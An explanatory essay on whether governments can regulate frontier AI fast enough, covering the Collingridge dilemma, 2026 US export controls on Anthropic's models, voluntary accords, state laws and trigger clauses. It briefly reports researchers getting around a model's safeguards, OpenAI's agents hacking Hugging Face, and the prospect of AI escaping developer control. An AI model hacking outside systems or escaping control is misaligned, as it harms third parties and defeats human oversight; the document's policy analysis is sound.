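Companies do not always lobby for delay. Anthropic supported the transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, its chief executive, Amodei, promises substantial money for a federal proposal that would require outside testing of the most capable models and let the government block dangerous ones. This support may speed up legislation, but it also gives a company more influence over the design of a law that would regulate it.

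Rivalry also slows institutional change. A company or country that accepts limits alone may fall behind competitors that do not, so each has a reason to wait for the others. Trump, for example, regards AI as critical to global competition and resists anything that might hinder the industry. A treaty can reassure rivals that they will all move together, but it also gives more parties the power to block action. Any one of 44 named countries can keep the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty from entering into force by refusing to ratify it.

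### Acting too early or too late

Even a government that could pass laws overnight would not always know what to put in them. David Collingridge described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people can change its course easily, but they know too little about the harm it will do. By the time they know, businesses and daily life depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. For example, the full harm from cars' traffic and pollution became clear only after people had built cities around them.

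Amodei applies the dilemma to the AI policy of 2023 and 2024. Anthropic suspected that future systems could help make biological weapons or escape human control, but it did not know exactly how these dangers would appear or how to test for them. A detailed law might have burdened companies with pointless duties and missed the worst risks. Anthropic therefore backed transparency rules, which would produce evidence for stricter laws later. Amodei now thinks the evidence justifies binding rules, but worries that governments' early steps are at least a year behind the technology.

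Writers on technology law call the lag of legislation behind technology the "pacing problem." It needs a different response from the Collingridge dilemma. Faster procedures would ease the pacing problem, but they would not help a legislature predict the harms of a new technology. More research could help with that, but the findings would be of little use if institutions then took five years to act on them.

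Rapid AI progress could also change why it becomes too late to act. Collingridge worried about technologies that become hard to control because society has come to depend on them. A company in the middle of an intelligence explosion could become hard to control because its lead was so large, even while its best systems were still secret.

Most experts surveyed in Europe expect governments to fall behind. For *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) ran a Policy Delphi, a survey in several rounds meant to bring out disagreements as well as consensus. In 2024 they questioned 29 policymakers, academics and other specialists over two rounds. Among respondents, 81% thought it likely or very likely that AI would develop too fast over the next ten years for governments to keep up, and 86% thought this undesirable. Although 86% considered strong global governance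 of AI by 2030 desirable, only 28% thought it likely.

The panel was small, and 174 of the 203 people invited did not take part. The AI industry supplied only two responses in the first round and one in the second, which may have made the panel more favorable to regulation. The panelists also answered before the incidents of 2026. They disagreed about whether law always lags behind technology. One argued that laws written without reference to a particular technology, such as the EU's data protection law, can set expectations that new inventions must meet. Several criticized the European Commission for enforcing that law weakly. Ojanen and colleagues see regulators' inaction over ChatGPT's conflicts with it as a further sign of how much enforcement matters.

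When asked what would keep the AI Act useful as technology changes, 84% of the panel rated enough resources for enforcement as important, the highest score of any option. Wording not tied to particular technologies scored lower. These answers suggest that a well-drafted law can still fail without enough staff to apply and update it.

### What slow procedures protect

Many delays in lawmaking are deliberate. In *Federalist* No. 73, written in 1788 to defend the proposed US Constitution, Alexander Hamilton argued that the presidential veto would guard against bad laws passed "through haste, inadvertence, or design." He accepted that it would also stop some good laws, but thought preventing the bad ones was worth the loss.

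Delay gives people time to find mistakes and gives those affected a chance to object. It can also stop an abuse of power. In June 2026 Senate Democrats, then in the minority, let a major surveillance law expire to gain leverage over Trump (Jalonick, 2026, *Emboldened Senate Democrats block even bipartisan bills in hardball approach*). They saw this as one of the few checks they had on the president, while Republicans called it a grave threat to national security. Abolishing such a power to pass an AI law faster would also make it easier for others to act quickly.

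Rules that are hard to change are easier to trust. A company may not invest in expensive safety equipment, and a foreign government may not agree to limits, if the next election could reverse the policy. Without the filibuster, the Senate could pass or repeal a safety law with 51 votes.

Hamilton's argument is weaker when technology moves quickly, because leaving the law alone no longer keeps conditions roughly as they are. If AI makes several years' worth of progress during a debate, the same law will apply to very different systems by the end. Delay still prevents bad laws, but it does more harm by holding up good ones.

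Some delays could be cut without harm. Officials can identify them by considering what would go wrong if they skipped the wait. A public comment period can reveal that a rule would not work, and a court review can stop an unlawful one. But California still lacked its official system for reporting AI incidents a month after the law took effect, and that delay made nobody safer. Most of the time a finished document spends waiting for an official to read it doesn't make anyone safer either.

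Other delays protect people now but may stop doing so. A new drug typically takes seven to eight years to pass through the regulatory process, according to Amodei. Part of that time is spent in trials, watching patients for side effects that would otherwise be missed. But if AI could reliably predict whether a drug is toxic, some animal testing would no longer add much safety. Amodei wants agencies to decide in advance what evidence would persuade them to accept such methods, so that they do not keep requiring unnecessary tests for years.

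People often disagree about which delays are useful. Supporters of the Senate's permitting bill say overly strict environmental rules hold up construction and keep energy expensive. The environmental group Earthjustice says the bill would weaken protections and limit access to the courts. Michael Gerrard, a law professor at Columbia University, says the bill would remove an important tool that some states have used to block projects they oppose, Lidovky.cz reports. A shorter deadline would not settle the dispute, because the two sides disagree about whether states should be able to block the projects at all.

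## What can governments do quickly?

Governments sometimes act much faster than usual. The table shows how long three American laws and two treaties took, measured from the event that prompted each one or from the start of formal talks.

| Measure | Start | End | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| US bank rescue | Lehman Brothers files for bankruptcy, September 15, 2008 | President Bush signs the law, October 3, 2008 | 18 days |
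| Patriot Act | Terrorist attacks, September 11, 2001 | President Bush signs the law, October 26, 2001 | 45 days |
| CARES Act, the largest US pandemic relief law of 2020 | President Trump declares a national emergency, March 13, 2020 | He signs the law, March 27, 2020 | 14 days |
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | Talks open in Moscow, July 15, 1963 | Entry into force, October 10, 1963 | 87 days |
| Montreal Protocol, on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer | Negotiations open, December 1986 | Entry into force, January 1989 | 2 years 1 month |

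If AI were progressing ten times as fast as it does today, it would make about 15 months' worth of progress at today's pace in the 45 days the Patriot Act took, and almost 21 years' worth in the 25 months the Montreal Protocol took.

### The work done beforehand

These times are misleading on their own, because in every case somebody had done much of the work earlier.

In April 2008, five months before the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, two US Treasury officials wrote a "break the glass" memo for a banking crisis. It proposed buying mortgage-related assets from banks and listed alternatives, including buying shares in the banks. When Lehman's bankruptcy froze lending, the Treasury sent Congress a three-page draft bill within days. The draft asked for $700 billion and would have barred courts from reviewing how the Treasury spent it. Congress added oversight, but the House still voted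 the bill down on September 29. The Dow Jones share index fell 7% that day, and the House passed a revised bill on October 3.

Within two weeks of the signing, the Treasury had switched from buying mortgage assets to buying bank shares. The original plan no longer suited the crisis, and officials could change it only because the law defined the assets broadly, which had worried Congress. But a congressional oversight panel estimated in 2009 that the Treasury had paid $254 billion for investments worth about $176 billion.

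The Patriot Act, which widened the government's surveillance powers, drew partly on proposals that Congress had rejected in 1996. House leaders replaced a version that the judiciary committee had approved unanimously, and many members voted on the new text without reading it. One section let investigators demand business records relevant to a terrorism case. The government later used it to collect the phone records of millions of Americans, and in 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the law had never allowed this. Congress had tried to guard against mistakes by making 16 provisions expire at the end of 2005, but in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent.

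The CARES Act got money out quickly because it used existing programs, such as state unemployment insurance and government-backed loans to small businesses, but it was also limited by those programs' weaknesses. Many states' computer systems were too old to calculate a share of each worker's lost wages, so Congress gave every recipient the same extra $600 a week. The economists Peter Ganong, Pascal Noel and Joseph Vavra estimated that about two-thirds of eligible workers could receive more in benefits than they had earned at work. The Small Business Administration relaxed its usual checks on borrowers. In 2023 its inspector general estimated that more than $200 billion in pandemic loans might have gone to fraud, though the agency's own estimate was far lower.

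In the treaty cases, negotiators gained speed by settling for less. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had been discussing a nuclear test ban since the 1950s but could not agree on inspections to check for underground tests. After the Cuban missile crisis, both superpowers wanted a success. Their negotiators finished the text in eleven days by leaving underground tests out of the ban, and those tests continued for decades.

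The Montreal Protocol built on the Vienna Convention of March 1985, which set out how governments could later limit ozone-destroying chemicals but imposed no limits itself. Two months later, British scientists reported a severe loss of ozone over Antarctica. The Protocol at first required countries only to halve their use of the main chemicals by the end of the century, but it also let them tighten the cuts without a new round of ratification. In 1990 they agreed to a complete phase-out.

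Cases picked for their speed make fast action look more common than it is. Four months after a gunman killed 20 children at Sandy Hook Elementary School in 2012, a bill to extend background checks on gun buyers failed in the Senate despite winning 54 votes. The three American laws also had the president's support, which a strong AI law now lacks, so their supporters had no veto to overcome.

### The export controls of June 2026

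The United States has acted on AI within days, but it used powers it already had. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released a model called Fable 5 to the public. It gave a small group of cybersecurity defenders and infrastructure providers Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic warned in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that without safeguards, people could misuse Fable 5's hacking skills to do serious damage, so a less capable model answered in its place on some topics.

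Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026) reports that researchers at Amazon found a way around these safeguards and that Amazon's chief executive told officials about it. On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny both models to all foreign nationals, including those it employed. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* reports that the company may have had as little as 90 minutes to comply. That evening Anthropic shut the models down for everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time.

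The government and Anthropic disagree about whether the export controls were necessary. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the government's concerns, according to Lawrence's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026). Anthropic replied that other models already on the market could do what the Amazon researchers had shown, and more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter. Outsiders could not easily judge the dispute because the government did not publicly identify a specific threat.

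The department eased the order in steps. On June 26, news broke that it was letting listed American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the remaining controls on June 30, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks itself, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Mythos 5 stayed limited to approved American organizations.

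The order also influenced OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, which released GPT-5.6 on June 26 to only a small group of partners at the government's request. The administration cleared the model for a broad launch in early July. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that companies now need the government's approval in practice because they have seen what can happen to one that refuses a request.

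### Problems with the order

The order might not have survived in court. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the department used an "is informed" letter, which confidentially tells a single company that it needs a license for a particular export. The letter covered every foreign national, but the rule it relied on was about military intelligence users in certain countries, such as Russia and China.

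The department also had to treat the use of a model as an export. Under its rules, giving technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export if it reveals the technology itself, such as source code. A person who sends Fable 5 a question receives only an answer. The government could argue that rivals can train a copy on large numbers of answers, but under the same rules, merely potential access to technology is not enough. A lawsuit filed on June 23, a week before the controls ended, challenged the order on these grounds. A future government could not be sure it had this power in a real emergency.

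Critics object more to how the government used its power than to the power itself. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* accepts that dangerous models probably need government oversight, but calls this decision arbitrary because it wasn't based on a formal test or agreed threshold. Secrecy also makes favoritism hard to detect. The Center for American Progress suggests that a president could give one party's election campaign early access to a new model and deny it to the other, or hold back one company's model to help a competitor.

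Such decisions are also unstable. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) cites the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who describe regulation by the president as less transparent, accountable and stable than laws or ordinary agency rules. A company cannot plan around criteria it has never seen, and it cannot count on the next administration to keep a private deal.

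Export controls are also a poor tool for slowing an intelligence explosion. The June order restricted who could use the models, but it did not stop Anthropic's American staff from developing their successors. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) argues that the order came under strain because comparable capabilities remained available elsewhere. If a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers learned in training, nobody can reliably withdraw the model.

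### Voluntary commitments

On June 2, ten days before the export controls, Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), an executive order that binds only federal agencies. It gave them 30 days to form a clearinghouse that finds and fixes software vulnerabilities, and 60 days to create a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities and design a voluntary framework for developers. Under the framework, a company can give the government access to a highly capable model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. An earlier version allowed 90 days, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026).

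The order expressly does not authorize compulsory licensing, and Just Security points out that it could not lawfully have done so because it relied on no statute that would allow it. But the order may have made a later licensing law easier to carry out. A compulsory system would need a way to measure when a model becomes dangerous, and NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that the order's test could serve that purpose.

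The agencies reportedly finished the framework in early August, about two months after the order. According to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), the administration had still not published it by mid-October, so outsiders did not know which models it covered. The test covers only hacking, and the 30 days of access come before a release, so they may never apply if a company keeps its best system for its own research.

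The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the heads of six companies signed on September 29, covers models during training as well as after release. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes its four layers of control, under which each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and behavior, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent auditor or evaluator, and have a committee of its board oversee the results. Trump called the Accord "morally binding," but nobody can enforce it in court. Microsoft's and Amazon's leaders attended the meeting without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

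On December 3, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to deadlines under the Accord, CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports. They agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027. They "will aim" to have the board committees meet by the same date in January. The December deadline doesn't require a completed audit. The auditors will report to a committee of the company's own board, and the Accord sets no legal penalty for a company that ignores them.

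Some companies have also promised to admit embedded evaluators, outside experts who work at the company with much the same access as staff. Anthropic committed to this in the fall of 2026 and OpenAI said it would follow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*. By October 15, six people from METR had offices and computers at Anthropic, and about as much access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. They could not see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* adds that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, though it can remove narrowly defined details, and METR can publicly dispute the removals.

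Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. The companies also choose who evaluates them, which gives evaluators a reason not to offend them. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told the Associated Press that outside auditing would remain "company-controlled" until the companies settle their commitments and make them public. A law could fix much of this, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists embedded evaluators among five elements for federal legislation. Even now, the arrangement lets some outsiders see how a company uses AI in its own research, which neither export controls nor pre-release review can do.

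### State laws as a stopgap

States have passed binding laws on frontier AI while Congress has not. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, gives them 72 hours to report incidents, and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

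Illinois goes further with SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027 and will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). AVERI, a nonprofit that develops standards for such audits and endorsed the bill, argues that auditors need deep and secure access to information that companies do not publish, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

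The audits may start too late. Wiblin says there is growing evidence that companies could fully automate AI research as early as 2027, and the resulting acceleration could begin before the first Illinois audit. Publishing, reporting and auditing also produce information but don't stop a company from training or releasing a dangerous system. Wiblin therefore wants California to take much stronger steps until Congress can act.

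California has shown that a state can recover quickly from a failed bill if it keeps working on the subject. After vetoing SB 1047 in September 2024, Governor Newsom asked three academics to lead a study of how to regulate frontier AI. The resulting report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), was published the following June and recommended transparency, whistleblower protections and a system for reporting harmful incidents. Newsom signed SB 53, which included all three, a year after the veto.

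Congress could undo this work by passing a law that overrides the states. Ramzanali and Lenhart describe a leaked draft from Anthropic that would have replaced state rules on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting, let companies pay their own evaluators, and made it very hard for the government to block a model. Anthropic has promised to rewrite parts of it. A strong federal law would be better than three different state laws, but a weak one that replaced them could reduce oversight.

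### Preparing for the next incident

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon argued that major policy changes become possible when a recognized problem, a workable proposal and a favorable political mood come together. These openings are usually short. An alarming incident can draw attention to the problem and change the mood, but somebody must already have a proposal ready.

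Info-Tech Research Group's *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup* (2026) reports that Hugging Face called for a rule requiring companies to disclose records of their agents' actions after OpenAI's agents hacked it in 2026. Wiblin thinks these hacks and Jacob Coxon's resignation did the most to build congressional support for action.

Wiblin expects a worse incident to change both what politicians want and how many of them want it. Lawmakers have so far tried to improve safety while interfering with companies as little as possible, but an angry public might come to see interference as good in itself. More legislators would take part, most of them knowing less about AI than those who work on it now, and they would need proposals they could explain to voters in a sentence. He guesses that many would settle on banning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

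A crisis is a bad time to work out what such a law should say, so Wiblin wants people to draft good bills now. The bank rescue and the Patriot Act suggest that a draft should specify who can use a new power, on what evidence, for how long, and how courts can review it. The Center for American Progress sees two bills already in Congress, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts at this.

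The Atlantic Council proposes the most detailed safeguards for an emergency power to withdraw an AI model. The government would first have to produce a written finding of broad, ongoing harm and send it to congressional committees within 48 hours. Its order would expire after 30 days unless officials renewed it with new evidence. This limit would suit rapid progress, because at ten times today's pace, 30 days would bring ten months of change. A good draft would also cover imminent harm, because requiring ongoing harm would stop the government from withdrawing a model that had not yet hurt anyone but was about to escape its developer's control.

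Emergency plans cover practical matters that a law usually leaves open, such as whom to call at each company, who can order a shutdown, and which hospitals or utilities would be in trouble if a model became unavailable overnight. The June order applied only to foreign nationals, but Americans lost access too because Anthropic could not tell foreign nationals apart from other users. Officials might have discovered this problem in an afternoon if they had gone through the steps with the company beforehand.

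Exercises are a cheap way to find such problems. In June 2024 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect American computer networks, held the federal government's first exercise on an AI security incident. Seven months later it published a guide to sharing information about such incidents. But an exercise helps only if someone acts on the results. In 2019 the Department of Health and Human Services ran Crimson Contagion, a simulation of a flu pandemic that began in China. Participants were confused about which agency was in charge, and much of that confusion returned when Covid arrived a few months later.

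Some plans need another government's cooperation. According to Amodei, the White House took steps in September 2026 to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Like a domestic contact list, a hotline takes little time to agree on, and it would be most useful in a crisis that moved too fast for governments to set one up.

### The five questions applied

The table shows the test applied to four ways governments can act quickly. Laws whose main provisions take effect only after a fixed trigger are a separate option and are not included.

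| Question | Order under existing powers | Voluntary commitments | State law | Emergency federal law drafted in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to set up | Hours or days | Weeks to a few months | About a year for SB 53, longer for Illinois audits | Weeks after a major incident |
| Who must agree | The responsible department, with the president's support | Each company | A legislature and governor, if Congress does not override them | Congress and the president, or two-thirds of both chambers |
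| When the chance expires | Once the model's weights are public or the system is out of control | Once a company gains more by breaking its promise than by keeping it | Once AI research accelerates out of public view | Once the government can no longer stop the systems involved |
| If AI advances faster | Officials can repeat it, but may not know about internal systems | Embedded evaluators can keep up, but yearly audits cannot | Fixed thresholds and reporting times become outdated | It depends on how broadly the drafters define the danger |
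| Can people undo it? | Yes, within weeks | Yes, and companies can leave when they like | Yes, by a new law | Yes, if it expires unless Congress renews it |

Orders under existing powers are by far the fastest option, and would probably remain available even during explosive growth. But officials can act only on dangers they know about. In June they learned of the flaw in Fable 5 because researchers at another company could test a model that was already on sale. Outsiders could not have tested a system that Anthropic used only for its own research. To use emergency powers against dangers in such systems, a government first needs embedded evaluators or compulsory reporting, which take months to set up.

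Voluntary commitments can fill that gap for a while, since companies can make them without an act of Congress or a crisis. But they are least reliable when the stakes are highest, because a company that is far ahead of its rivals and extending its lead has more to gain from excluding evaluators. Governments should turn those commitments into law while the companies still say they support them.

The reversibility of an emergency law is harder to judge. An expiry date makes the law easy to end in principle, but the agencies that use a new power will argue for keeping it, as they did with the Patriot Act. Requiring new evidence for each renewal would help if Congress or a court could see the evidence and reject it.

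## Can laws be written now to take effect as AI advances?

A legislature can vote early on a rule that takes effect only if AI reaches a stated point. An emergency law, even one drafted in advance, would still need votes during the emergency. The legislature has to decide in advance what companies must do, which observable event or measurement (the trigger) brings the rule into force, who declares that AI has reached it, and what happens after that. People who doubt that AI will ever get that far give up little by agreeing to the rule.

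Such laws work best when nobody can dispute the trigger. In 2005 South Dakota passed an abortion ban that would apply only if the Supreme Court let states impose one. The Court did so on June 24, 2022, and the ban took effect the same day.

Statistics are less reliable triggers. Under a 1970 federal law, unemployed Americans get extra weeks of benefits when the share of insured workers drawing benefits in their state passes a set level. By the recession of 1990 and 1991, a smaller proportion of unemployed people were claiming benefits, so the figure understated unemployment. Few states reached the level, and Congress had to pass a separate emergency law.

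### Four ways to decide early

An if-then commitment is a promise, usually by a company, to take a precaution if its systems reach a certain capability. A trigger statute puts the same kind of rule into law. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, suggests that public bodies adopt such rules for their own use of AI, so that worrying capabilities or patterns of misuse automatically trigger independent review or suspension. Xavier has not tested the idea in practice.

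A legislature can also delegate to an agency the power to write and update rules within set limits. California's vetoed SB 1047 shows why this could help. The bill would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months after the legislature passed it, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model. The final training run for that model's base version apparently cost less than $6 million. An agency could have changed the $100 million threshold without a new bill.

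But federal agencies take about four years on average to finish a rule, so a law that relies on updates should set deadlines for those updates and allow shortened procedures. The Supreme Court has also limited how much Congress can leave to agencies, which makes a vague grant of power risky.

With an expiry clause, a rule or power takes effect now and ends on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. This protects against mistakes, but a useful law can lapse because a minority blocks its renewal, as a surveillance law did in June 2026.

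### What happened to the companies' commitments

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the best-known set of if-then commitments, in 2023. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the original policy required the company to pause training more powerful models if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures.

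AI companies began loosening their commitments in 2025. In April, OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In May, Anthropic narrowed its next security level so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, about a week before applying that level to a new model.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the pause. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reports that under the new policy, the company would not stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released one at least as capable. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead." Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the chief executives of Anthropic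 and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation.

Anthropic replaced the pause with published safety goals and risk reports that outsiders review. It has met at least one goal early, an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards. But Anthropic can change the goals, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* archives those it has completed or "meaningfully modified."

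The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that Anthropic broke promises that others had relied on, making it harder for companies and governments to trust each other. He credits Anthropic with announcing the change openly. He also notes that the original policy led OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own frameworks, and that California and New York later put the idea into law. The commitments therefore served more as a model for legislation than as a restraint on Anthropic.

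In November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). The pause is voluntary, and the company can end it.

### Keeping options open

Companies' promises are weak, but detailed laws can be wrong. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) propose that governments avoid strict rules for now and spend almost without limit on building the ability to regulate well later. They assume that within ten years AI could change society as much as the industrial revolution did, that nobody knows what its risks will look like, and that governments need years to prepare.

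Companies would first report safety tests and security measures to a federal agency, and independent auditors would later check their claims. The burden would be small. A reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed and the government later abandoned would have required about five companies to each send an email every few months. Federal law would also protect employees who disclose a serious danger, even if their employer had broken no law.

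Congress would also build expertise by giving the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that tests AI models, a permanent legal basis and more money, since its British counterpart has about ten times the funding. A reserve corps of private experts could advise the government in an emergency. Federal security standards would help companies protect their models, because a government cannot control a model that a foreign state has already stolen. Congress would leave state AI laws alone until it had decided on its own rules.

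Winter and Bullock prefer this to detailed rules because governments predict technology badly and find it hard to change course. In 1992 Congress passed a law on home audio taping that personal computers soon made mostly obsolete. Amodei describes the same problem inside Anthropic. He writes that if safety requirements were a fixed list, the ones that matter little could easily take up 95% of the effort, while some of the biggest risks would not be on the list.

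The approach is also easier to pass. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which covers legislation through June 2026, finds that the strictest state bills failed, while modest ones that followed industry practice became law.

The weakness of Winter and Bullock's proposal is that an agency can be ready to regulate without having the authority to do it. By their count, Congress passed only 27 laws in 2023. If AI progress became explosive, a well-informed agency might recognize the danger and then spend the remaining months waiting for Congress to vote. Winter and Bullock do recommend if-then rules as one flexible tool. The faster AI might advance, the more their proposal depends on Congress passing some of those rules early.

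### A law with the power to block

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) sets out the details of the testing law that Amodei promised to back with money.

The proposed law would apply to developers that train models with more than 10^25 computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These developers would test for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. They would publish a risk report at least every six months. Within six months of the law's passage, they would also have to start hiring independent evaluators, who would see the unredacted report, test the best models and publish their own assessment.

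Officials could act against a company only after showing one of four things: a report or evaluation was missing, the evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest, the evaluator lacked enough time or access, or the company or its evaluator had found that the model posed a significant risk of catastrophe despite its safeguards. The officials' own belief that a model was dangerous would not be enough. If they showed one of the four, they could seek fines, stop the company from deploying further models until it fixed the problem, or in extreme cases restrict a model already in use.

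The framework offers several safeguards against favoritism, which legislators could combine. The agency might have to sue instead of issuing orders itself, except for temporary orders against imminent dangers, which would lapse unless a court upheld them. It would have to treat equally capable models alike, and companies could appeal quickly. The Commerce Department's order against Anthropic that same month had none of these protections.

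Eight days earlier, OpenAI had published a proposal under which the evaluator could not block a release, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). *MARKUP* adds that most of the institutions OpenAI's plan needs do not exist yet. Anthropic acknowledges a similar gap in its framework, which is that there are few qualified evaluators. The power to block a model based on an evaluator's findings is of little use until someone can do the evaluation, so Anthropic's law also depends on the capacities that Winter and Bullock want.

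Reporting every six months would also be too slow if AI advanced rapidly. At ten times today's pace, AI would make the progress that now takes five years between one report and the next. The framework says that reports may need to become more frequent, but leaves the government to decide when.

### Why compute thresholds age

Many AI laws use training compute to decide which models they cover, because companies can measure it before a model exists. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommended using compute only as a first filter to pick out models for closer examination. It also recommended that regulators update the thresholds and combine them with other measures.

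A fixed compute threshold misses more of the dangerous models as training becomes more efficient. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls to about a sixth of its previous level each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and 2.8 × 10^24 in two.

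Anthropic supported the 10^26 threshold in California's SB 53 but has asked for 10^25 since June 2026. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says the higher threshold left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules. Lowering the threshold tenfold offsets about 15 months of efficiency gains at today's pace. It would offset about five months of gains if progress were three times as fast, and less than seven weeks if it were ten times as fast.

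The same threshold covers a growing number of ordinary models as companies buy more chips. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. Epoch AI, a research group, concludes that regulators must either handle a large number of models or keep raising the threshold. But a higher threshold would miss the efficient models that worry Anthropic. Anthropic proposes adding a test of company size, which would keep the number of regulated companies small but exempt a small company with a dangerous model.

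A law can account for what models gain from extra computing power during use by testing what finished models can do. No update to the figure would capture those gains.

### A trigger clause, worked through

The following example clause, written for this reference, would apply to any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

> If AI systems lead at least half of a company's AI research and development over any 30-day period, the company must tell the agency within two days. The agency has five days to declare the trigger met. If it does nothing, the rule takes effect anyway. From then on, the company may not use a more capable model, internally or externally, until an independent evaluator has tested it for catastrophic risks. If the evaluator finds a significant risk, the agency may forbid the model's use for up to 60 days, but must ask a court to approve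 the order within seven days. The rule expires after two years unless Congress renews it.

The clause mentions internal use because rules often fail to cover it, as Joe Kwon and Stephen Casper argued in a January 2026 paper on American and European regulation. For example, the first definition of "deploy" in *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) is making a model available to a third party. A trigger tied only to that event would not cover a model that a company kept for its own research.

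Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* already includes this measure. If the share led by AI kept rising from August's 26% by five percentage points a month, it would reach half in January 2027. If it kept growing by the same factor each month as it has since March, it would pass half by early October 2026. A company might therefore meet the trigger before Congress passed the bill. The clause would then impose costs immediately, like an ordinary law, and would lose the support of those who had expected it never to apply.

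If progress slowed and the share stalled at 40%, the rule would never take effect, and companies would pay only for the measuring. The rule could also take effect unnecessarily, because AI might take over half the work, mostly the easy half, without speeding up research much. Evaluators would then spend two years testing models that posed little danger before the rule expired.

Up to 37 days could pass between the start of the 30-day period and the declaration. During that delay, AI would make almost four months of progress at three times today's pace, and about a year of progress at ten times the pace. The trigger should come well before progress is that fast, since even in the explosive case, progress would take about 17 months after full automation to reach a tenfold pace. But the rule would work only if evaluators were already in place. Measuring over seven days instead of 30 would shorten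 the delay by more than three weeks but would cause more false alarms.

**A company might game the measure.** It could have an employee approve each AI decision with a click and call the work human-led, or relabel research as product development. Westover and Sheffield (2026) argue in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* that a definition has to hold up even when companies reframe their work, and that it is better to count too much than too little. The clause could therefore count all technical work as AI research unless the company showed otherwise, let evaluators check a sample of the records, and treat missing records as meeting the trigger. A company that avoided the rule by actually keeping AI's share of its research below half would not be gaming it, because it would have slowed the automation the rule is meant to catch.

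Formal compliance can also hide a company's real practice. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework for SB 53 and kept its own separate policy. He doubts that a law can specify a risk report that a determined company could not game.

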